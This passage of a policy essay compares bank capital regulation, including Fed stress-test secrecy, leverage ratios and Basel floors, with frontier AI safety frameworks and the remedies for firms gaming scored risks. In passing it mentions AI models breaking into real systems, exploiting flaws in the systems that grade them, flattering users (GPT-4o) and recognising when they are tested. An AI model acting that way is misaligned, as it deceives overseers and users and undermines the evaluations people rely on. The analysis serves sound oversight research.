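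Voluntary rules sometimes have real effects. OpenAI delayed Astra under a policy it had written itself, and Moonshot announced its cuts before any Chinese law required them. In October, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and to restrict tools that help find security flaws, according to ChinaTechNews. The draft appeared only about a week before Moonshot's announcement, so the company must have changed the training data before the draft came out, though it may have expected rules of this kind. A law like this would also widen the gap between the consequences of cybersecurity risks and those of harms such as emotional dependence, and that gap is one of the conditions for steering.

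### Few firms and few recorded losses

The German study of internal models drew on data from 1,603 banks, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Suppose there are six, and three have a model close to a threshold. An investigator finds that all three moved more staff onto the scored risk than any of the other three did. That is the clearest possible result from six companies, yet it would happen by chance one time in 20, and a less clear result would be almost no evidence that the threshold affected staffing.

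Banks also have long records of which borrowers failed to repay, although their safest borrowers give them few defaults to learn from. AI evaluators often have to predict dangers that have never occurred, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can do so reliably. Developers hope that a weaker "precursor" ability will appear well before the dangerous one and give them time to prepare. But the gap between the two may be shorter than the time between tests, or a single advance in training may produce both at once.

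AI researchers have an advantage over economists because they can repeat experiments. Moonshot could compare versions of a model trained with and without security material, but nobody can rerun the years before 2008 with different risk weights. However, experiments like Moonshot's only show how training changes a model. To detect steering, investigators have to find out how a rule changes a company, and the small number of firms is a serious obstacle to that.

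### Do named categories attract safety work or crowd it out?

Naming a risk might bring more people and money to AI safety overall, or it might take them away from unnamed risks.

Barnett and Thiergart give some support to the idea that evaluations attract attention to the risks they measure, although they also warn against relying on evaluations as the main way to keep AI safe. They argue that test results give people in government and industry something concrete to discuss. A worrying result can build support for stricter safety requirements, more oversight or limits on development. Research on evaluations can also improve methods that others then use for different risks.

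OpenAI's account of August 2026 supports the idea that such work also helps with other risks. The changes it made after the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating went well beyond hacking. They included training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and less inclined to exploit flaws in the systems that grade them. OpenAI might have made these changes after the break-in even without a cybersecurity threshold, so it's hard to say how much the category contributed.

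In another case, OpenAI acted on a risk that had no threshold, long-range autonomy, which was only a research category in its framework. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. This counts against the view that developers respond only to scored risks. It gives little support to the view that naming a risk attracts effort, because the failures seem to have prompted the work.

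Leicht, by contrast, thinks the present system favours dramatic demonstrations of what a model can do, because they attract press coverage and make the developer's product look powerful. Measuring how often a model misbehaves brings much less attention, since a 1% rate makes almost as good a headline as a 50% rate. He suggests tests of abilities might therefore displace research on models' tendencies or on narrower harms.

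Leicht presents this as a possibility and gives no figures for it. He also blames publicity more than formal thresholds, so this displacement could occur even if no framework attached duties to a result. Developers have since published several tests of their models' tendencies, including OpenAI's test with a planted hacking target and Anthropic's exercises with no permitted solution. Both companies built these tests after their models had broken into real systems, so the tests may be a response to those incidents more than a sign that the incentives Leicht describes have changed.

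Staffing figures would be the best way to decide between the two views. Anthropic's security drive took about 150 engineers from product work, so it did not directly reduce the number of people working on other safety problems. But this figure covers one project at one company, and the number working on each risk could have changed in other ways.

Computing power provides a small example of crowding out. OpenAI paused research jobs when a cybersecurity finding led it to tighten security around Astra. Those jobs seem to have included some safety work, since the company prioritized safety and alignment for its more secure systems. The finding seems to have delayed research on other risks, at least briefly.

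On the whole, these cases fit spillover slightly better than crowding out. But most of them come from the companies' own accounts of the months around a public crisis, when managers could easily justify spending more on every kind of safety. Crowding out would be more likely in ordinary times, when a team with a fixed budget has to choose its next project. It would also leave less evidence, because the crowded-out projects would never have been started.

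### Which banking results carry over

| What banks and insurers did | Does it carry over to AI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a scored risk with an unscored one | Hardly at all for models' abilities | General training tends to raise them together |
| Took more risk within a category | Weakly | Most duties depend on a few thresholds, so only borderline models have much to gain |
| Reported their own risks as too low | Strongly | Developers have more discretion than banks and face fewer outside checks |
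| Improved a score without reducing the risk | Strongly | Developers can train the model itself to do well on a test |

Where a finding about banks carries over strongly, AI developers have the motive and the means to act as banks did, but that doesn't show how often they do. The best evidence of actual behaviour concerns scores that overstate safety. Anthropic's narrow training on dilemmas produced such a score, though without any intention to mislead. For self-assigned ratings, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that developers may behave like banks, but OpenAI clearly accepted an unfavourable result when it rated Astra.

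The banking studies are much less useful for judging whether scoring one risk draws safety staff away from others. They mostly measured what banks bought and reported, and a developer could neglect an unlisted risk without changing its product or its published scores.

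## Secret tests, crude limits and supervisors' judgement as remedies

Regulators who think firms are managing their scores instead of their risks can hide the details of the test, add a limit too simple to get around, or have people look for dangers the scores miss. Bank regulators have tried all three, and AI developers and lawmakers have begun to try them. Each solves some problems but tends to create others.

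### What secrecy prevents and what it costs

In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, warned that if banks knew exactly how the Fed's stress test worked, they would take risks in the areas it measured badly. Banks complained that because the test's workings were secret, they could prepare carefully and still fail. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows how both sides could be right.

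In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate. The bank wants the risky asset whatever its value, because other people bear part of any damage. The public gains only if the asset would hold enough of its value. A bank with the safe asset always passes the test, while a bank with the risky asset passes only if the regulator's estimate is above a set level. If it fails, it has to give up the asset and bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

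If the regulator reveals its estimate in advance, the bank buys every risky asset that will pass, including those it knows to be bad. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank buys the asset only when

*p* × *u* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* > *c* ÷ (*u* + *c*)

Here *p* is the chance of passing, given what the bank knows, *u* is the bank's gain from passing and *c* is its cost from failing. Bad assets are less likely to pass, so secrecy deters banks most from choosing those. But it can also deter banks from choosing good assets that the regulator might misjudge.

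Suppose, with invented numbers, that *u* is 2 and *c* is 6, so the bank needs a 75% chance of passing, and that three kinds of asset are equally common.

| Asset | Value to the public | Chance of passing the normal test | Chance of passing an easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | −10 | 30% | 50% |
| Decent | +2 | 70% | 80% |
| Excellent | +4 | 95% | 98% |

When the regulator publishes its estimates and uses the normal test, the public gains 0.73 on average. Secrecy raises this to 1.27, although the bank now avoids decent assets as well as bad ones. An easier secret test gives the highest gain, 1.84, because the bank will then buy decent assets but still avoid bad ones. Leitner and Williams prove more generally that secrecy beats full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely.

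Partial disclosure can be better still when a bank doesn't much mind failing. If *c* were only 0.5, the bank would buy anything with more than a 20% chance of passing, including bad assets. To stop it from buying bad assets by secrecy alone, the regulator would need a test so hard that many good assets failed too. The regulator can instead tell the bank whether its estimate is above or below some cutoff. A bank told "below" expects to fail and stays away, but a bank told "above" may buy an asset it knows to be bad.

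Full disclosure can be the better policy if banks differ a lot and the regulator must use the same pass mark for all of them, because a test easy enough to reassure cautious banks would let reckless ones gamble. Leitner and Williams also cite evidence from Gissler and colleagues that uncertainty over mortgage rules led banks to make fewer mortgages. Keeping banks guessing about stress tests therefore probably does some harm too, even if nobody has measured it.

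### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

The Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test covered 32 banks and assumed a recession in which unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by about 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%. Since 2020, each bank's result has helped set its capital requirement. The Fed takes the projected fall in the bank's risk-weighted capital ratio and adds a year of planned dividends. If the ratio falls from 12% to 9% and the dividends come to 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, the bank needs a buffer of 3.5%. A bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets would need $5 billion less capital for each percentage point it cut from the projected fall.

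For years the Fed described its stress-test models only in outline. From 2019 it gave more detail and showed how the models treated some sample loan portfolios. Even this limited disclosure can affect what banks hold, according to the economists' own summary of their paper *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Duke University, 2020). Banks may prefer the sample portfolios because they know how the Fed will score them, and so end up exposed to the same losses.

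In December 2024 banking groups sued the Fed for more openness and a say in the rules. On 24 October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of every model. It also proposed to invite comments on each year's scenario, and on any important change to a model before using it.

Fed staff make the case for publishing its stress-test models in the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025). They argue that outsiders could find mistakes in the models, banks could plan their lending without fear of a surprise, and investors could judge banks better. The public would also have more reason to believe that the Fed wasn't adjusting the models to get a result it wanted.

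The Federal Reserve's full proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), concedes that banks could use the information to arrange their assets to minimise their capital requirements, and that risks could build up where the models were too lenient. To limit this, the Fed would test banks on what they held on 30 September, before it published the scenario in October, so that they could not adjust those holdings to the scenario. For the part of the test that covers trading, it could pick any date in a full year instead of a five-month period, which would make it harder for a bank to look safe only on the date tested.

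Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models understated. They might also buy hedges for the test, though they could not realistically maintain them in a crisis. He expected the comments to push the models toward lower loss estimates, since banks object only to models that overstate their losses. If publication turned out to be a mistake, the Fed could not undo it.

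Barr also objected to changes in the models themselves. The new models of credit, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a new model of banks' revenue to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on estimates from the banking industry, which would have an incentive to make them optimistic.

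A bank might exploit a predictable scenario by taking on interest-rate risk. The Fed bases its scenario on past American recessions, in which interest rates usually fell. Long-dated bonds gain value when rates fall, so a bank that held a lot of them could look safer in such a test, even though it would be heavily exposed to a rise in rates. The Fed can add unusual risks to a scenario, but Barr thought the new rules for designing scenarios would limit its ability to do so.

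American regulators had tied capital to a stress test once before, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee mortgages and that the government had to rescue in 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator never updated its mortgage model while the rule was in force, and that its house-price scenario was too mild. An earlier draft, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), notes that the regulator had fully disclosed the test. These faults left the test too weak, but they don't show that the companies chose mortgages to suit it. The episode therefore supports Barr's fear that published models will become outdated more than it supports his fear of gaming.

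In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took public comments into account. Michelle Bowman, its head of supervision, said the delay would let the Fed correct any faults first. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, replied that the freeze was an example of the stagnation he had warned about, because requirements would no longer follow banks' current risks. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the projected fall in banks' capital in June's stress test was the smallest since 2020, which could mean that banks were safer or that the test was easier.

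The Fed adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will also average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article from a Chinese financial news site. According to the same article, the Fed expects the changes, including the averaging, to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the bigger loss.

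Averaging a bank's last two results makes planning easier but slows the response to new risk. If the latest result called for a buffer of 5% and the previous one for 3%, the bank would need only 4%. Barr noted that the proposal did not try to estimate how much gaming would reduce capital. No evidence of that can exist yet, because the published models haven't been used to set a requirement.

### Private tests for AI models

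AI developers can accidentally train on a public test because its questions spread across the websites they collect text from. A private test avoids this problem and can help detect it in public tests. If a model does much better on public questions than on private ones of the same difficulty, it was probably trained on the public ones.

In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that had become a standard public benchmark. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, which secrecy could have prevented. But OpenAI also found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Secrecy would have made that fault harder to find, because outsiders could not have examined the tests. The Fed's staff argued for publishing their models for the same reason.

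Secrecy also requires the tester and the developer to be different organisations. OpenAI chooses and runs many of its own safety tests, so keeping the questions from the public doesn't stop OpenAI from preparing for them. Outside testers such as Irregular, SecureBio and Britain's AI Security Institute can keep their tests secret from a developer, but they lose some of this advantage if the developer can submit many versions and learn from the scores, as companies could on Chatbot Arena.

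Hiding the questions doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, either. Checking samples of the model's ordinary work, chosen after the work is done, would be the nearest equivalent to the Fed's unpredictable trading date. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal models could provide such samples, but outsiders would need access to them.

Leitner and Williams' model also suggests that secret AI tests could deter useful work. A developer that couldn't tell how a regulator would score an AI model's knowledge of viruses might remove material that would help vaccine researchers. This is only an inference from the theory. The effect would matter most if failing had serious consequences, such as delaying a launch for months.

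### A limit that ignores risk

Unlike a secret test, the leverage ratio uses a public formula, but the formula offers little to exploit because it requires the same capital for every asset.

The imaginary bank from earlier has $8 million of capital and holds both loans and long-dated bonds. Its risk-weighted requirement limits it to $100 million of loans, and only the leverage limit restrains its bonds. Suppose the regulator raises the capital required under the leverage limit from 3% of total assets to 5%.

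| | 3% limit | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 100 |
| Bonds | 167 | 60 |
| Average risk weight | 37% | 63% |
| Profit per year | 3.67 | 2.60 |
| Loss on bonds if rates rise 2 points | about 27 | about 10 |

The bank's mix of assets now looks riskier because it has sold most of its bonds, which had a weight of zero, but it would lose much less if rates rose. With room for only 60 of bonds, it also has a new incentive to choose those with higher yields, which usually carry more risk.

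Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2020), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, found this behaviour after American regulators adopted a tighter leverage rule for the largest banks. Banks covered by the rule moved into riskier, higher-yielding securities compared with other banks. The shift began almost exactly when regulators finalised the rule in 2014, although it did not take effect until 2018. Banks added risky securities rather than only selling safe ones.

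That is good evidence of steering, since it combines timing with a comparison between firms. But the banks' overall risk did not rise, apparently because those most constrained by the rule increased their capital. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, reached a similar conclusion for European banks. In both their theory and data, a leverage limit encourages the banks it constrains to take somewhat more risk, but the extra capital more than offsets this, so highly indebted banks become less likely to get into serious trouble.

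A crude limit can be worth having even though it steers firms, but it leaves large gaps. The leverage ratio restricts how many bonds a bank can own but not how long they take to mature. It also relies on the bank's official capital, so where the AOCI filter keeps bond losses out of the risk-weighted ratio, it keeps them out of the leverage ratio too. And because the limit requires as much capital for safe assets as for risky ones, it can discourage banks from holding and trading government bonds. American regulators loosened it for the largest banks in 2025 partly for that reason.

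### A floor under banks' own estimates

Regulators set a different backstop for banks that calculate their own risk weights. Under the Basel rules, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what they would be under the regulators' fixed weights, so using internal models can reduce them by at most 27.5%.

Suppose a bank has €400 billion of risk-weighted assets under the fixed weights but €240 billion under its own models. The floor raises the lower figure to €290 billion. At 8%, the bank needs €23.2 billion of capital instead of €19.2 billion, and it gains nothing by lowering its estimates further.

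The floor catches only extreme results, so a bank above it can still gain from moderate dishonesty. If an honest estimate would put a bank's risk-weighted assets at 85% of the standard figure, the bank could understate them by an eighth and stay above the floor, at just over 74%. Behn and colleagues found understatement of roughly this size when they compared German banks' estimates for the same company.

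Once a bank is at the floor, its required capital depends on the fixed weights, so it can again replace a steady borrower with a shaky one in the same category without needing more capital.

### Triggers based on general capability

The closest AI equivalent of a leverage ratio would be a trigger that doesn't depend on a list of dangers. Computing power can serve as one, but better algorithms keep reducing the amount a developer needs to reach a given capability. Kaplan's December 2026 post for Anthropic on pacing the frontier instead discusses triggers based on a model's general capability. If dangerous abilities tend to rise with useful ones, such a trigger could activate safeguards before anyone had thought of the particular danger.

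One way to measure general capability is to combine many benchmarks into a single score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one such index, explains that it uses a technique from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. In its simplest form:

share of questions solved = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

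Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *k* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Because the method puts every test on the same scale, a model can be scored without taking all of them. This means a developer can't avoid a score by skipping a benchmark, and testers can replace old benchmarks without starting the index over. Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos Preview with a version that included some of its own internal benchmarks, so outsiders can check less of the result.

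A threshold on such an index would need a wide margin for error. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154, with a plausible range of about 152 to 158. If a law had set the threshold at 155, Google and its regulator could have used the same data to reach opposite conclusions about whether the model exceeded it.

The measurement gets worse when models become too capable for the tests. With *k* at 1, a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty solves 50% of it, and a model two points better solves 88%. If the test's difficulty is three points below the weaker model's ability, the two solve 95% and 99%, and a few faulty questions could hide the difference. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, warns that tests hard enough to show what a model can't do are becoming scarce, although companies rely on such results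 to justify releasing models. The post raises the possibility of using problems that nobody has solved yet. A model's failure on these would give some evidence of its limits, but testers can't know in advance how hard each problem is.

Under a general trigger, a developer also gets no credit for removing a danger. Moonshot removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, for example, but this would have changed little about the company's duties under such a trigger. A leverage ratio has the same fault, because a bank gets no reward for choosing a safer asset.

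Harm can also come from a model's tendencies, as GPT-4o's flattery did, without a jump in capability. A general-capability trigger might have imposed safeguards on GPT-4o, but OpenAI could not have learned from it that the flattering update was worse than the one before.

### When supervisors use their judgement

Supervisors can act on risks that no formula includes. According to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*, Barr favours relying more on their judgement for risks specific to one bank, along with higher minimum capital for all banks and stress tests that do not determine capital requirements. Banks would then gain less from gaming the test, and the Fed could change the scenario freely to look for weaknesses.

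Some evidence suggests that scrutiny works. The Fed's 2025 proposal cites a study of Europe's stress tests by Kok and colleagues, which links lower risk-taking more to supervisors' scrutiny of banks than to publication. Supporters of disclosure also rely on supervisors. The risk managers' association GARP (2026) quotes their argument that examiners can guard against gaming by watching for changes in banks' portfolios and making sure that banks' capital matches the risk.

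That reply depends on supervisors who notice the change and act in time. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors noticed but acted too late. In June 2026 Barr warned that the Fed and other regulators were weakening supervision as well as regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s Barr Warns Bank Deregulation Threatens Financial Stability* (2026). If he is right, the Fed is publishing its models while weakening the main safeguard against their misuse.

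Relying on supervisors' judgement has drawbacks for honest banks too. A bank that can't predict what its supervisor will object to is in much the same position as one facing a secret test, and may avoid useful lending. Its supervisor may also treat a competitor more gently. A fixed formula is easier to apply equally and to defend in court.

### Duties to look for unlisted risks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is meant to make judgement part of a developer's duties. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four specified systemic risks, the same four that OpenAI lists in its Frontier Governance Framework. Signatories must also look for other risks by considering possible harms to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using information such as past incidents and experience with similar models.

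This duty addresses neglect. It resembles the search for "unknown unknowns" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which OpenAI dropped in 2025, except that a regulator can ask to see the results. It also weakens one form of steering, because a company can't defend itself by pointing out that a risk wasn't listed.

It is hard to check whether a company has really looked for other risks. If it finds none, there may have been none to find, or it may not have tried hard. A company also has a reason not to search too well, since finding a new risk creates new work. OpenAI may have considered other risks when it assessed individual models, but so far the open part of the duty has not led it to add a category to its published framework.

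### Reports of what went wrong

Incident reports can reveal risks that neither the company nor the regulator listed. The EU code sets reporting deadlines by the type of harm, not the capability behind it. A signatory must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model may be involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten.

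Such reports could serve as AI's equivalent of banks' default records, but AI incidents are much harder to count. A chatbot's part in a user's breakdown may go unnoticed unless a relative reads the conversations. A company that monitors its models closely will also find more incidents than one that doesn't. If the public or regulators treat a high count as proof of a dangerous product, companies will have a reason to monitor less. Regulators could reduce that incentive by punishing companies more heavily for failing to monitor or report incidents than for the incidents themselves. Even then, a report comes after the harm, which is too late for the rare disasters that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

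### Outsiders inside the company

Developers can also let outsiders look for problems before a release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. It calls this work open-ended, meaning that outside teams use their own methods instead of running OpenAI's tests. That makes the testing less predictable, though each assessment, as OpenAI describes it, is still limited to a named capability or risk area.

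In November 2026 OpenAI went further and embedded outside assessors in the company. American bank supervisors have long done something similar by stationing examiners at the largest banks. An embedded assessor can see what a test of a finished model misses, such as how staff use a model before release, which warnings managers set aside, and whether a team has moved from one risk to another. An investigator would need to know about such a move to tell steering from neglect.

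Embedded assessors who depend on the company for access lack the legal powers of bank examiners, whom a bank can't send away for asking awkward questions. They may see only what the company agrees to show them, and may be unable to publish what it considers confidential. If they work beside the same staff for months, they could also come to share the staff's assumptions. Bank examiners face that danger too, despite their legal powers.

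### Liability and insurance

A company that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, whether or not any framework lists it. But this incentive fails for the largest harms because the company can't pay for them. Suppose a developer with $50 billion of assets creates a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would cost $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $50 million. If it considered only its own losses, it would spend on prevention as if the disaster were a tenth as bad. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Bank owners are in the same position when deposit insurance covers losses beyond their capital.

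A law could require developers to insure against such harm. Insurers that might have to pay have reason to inspect developers, and to charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. But insurance also protects developers from the cost of their mistakes, which can make them less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts outweigh this effect. Trout has a stake in the question because he works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

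Trout finds that some insurers have enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. He thinks insurance could do the most good against catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent those.

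But Trout does not expect a suitable insurance market to appear without help. Policies typically exclude catastrophes of this kind, and a few competing insurers could each gain business by scrutinising developers less. He therefore favours a narrow legal requirement that would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. Each developer would then have an interest in the others' safety, because a disaster at one would cost them all. He would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary, because that would bring in no outside money or scrutiny.

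Insurance could also recreate the problem it was meant to solve. To set a premium, an insurer has to sort developers and their practices by risk, and developers will learn which practices reduce the premium. But an insurer loses money when its categories are wrong, so it has a stronger reason to correct them than a company has to correct its own framework. That incentive is weakest for rare disasters, where an insurer could use bad categories for decades without paying a claim. Liability also does little about harms that nobody can trace to one company, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections.

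### Which remedy fits which gap

| Remedy | Gap it closes best | Weakness or new gap |
|---|---|---|
| Secret tests and unpredictable dates | Firms prepare for a test they can predict | Outsiders can't find errors in the test, and firms may avoid useful work |
| Leverage ratio | A risky asset has a low or zero weight | Banks prefer riskier assets, since all need the same capital |
| 72.5% floor | Banks' own estimates are far too low | Moderate understatement survives, and fixed categories matter again |
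| General-capability trigger | Nobody listed the dangerous ability | It misses harmful tendencies and gives no credit for removing a danger |
| Supervisory review | The formula leaves out a known risk | Supervisors may act late or treat firms unequally |
| Duty to look for unlisted risks | Nobody has looked for the risk | Regulators can't easily tell whether a company searched properly |
| Incident reporting | Nobody can check a company's own ratings | Reports come after the harm, and companies that monitor less report less |
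| Embedded assessors | Developers grade themselves and use models internally | Access may depend on the company's consent |
| Liability and insurance | A harm has no category but has identifiable victims | Some harms are too large to pay for or too hard to trace |
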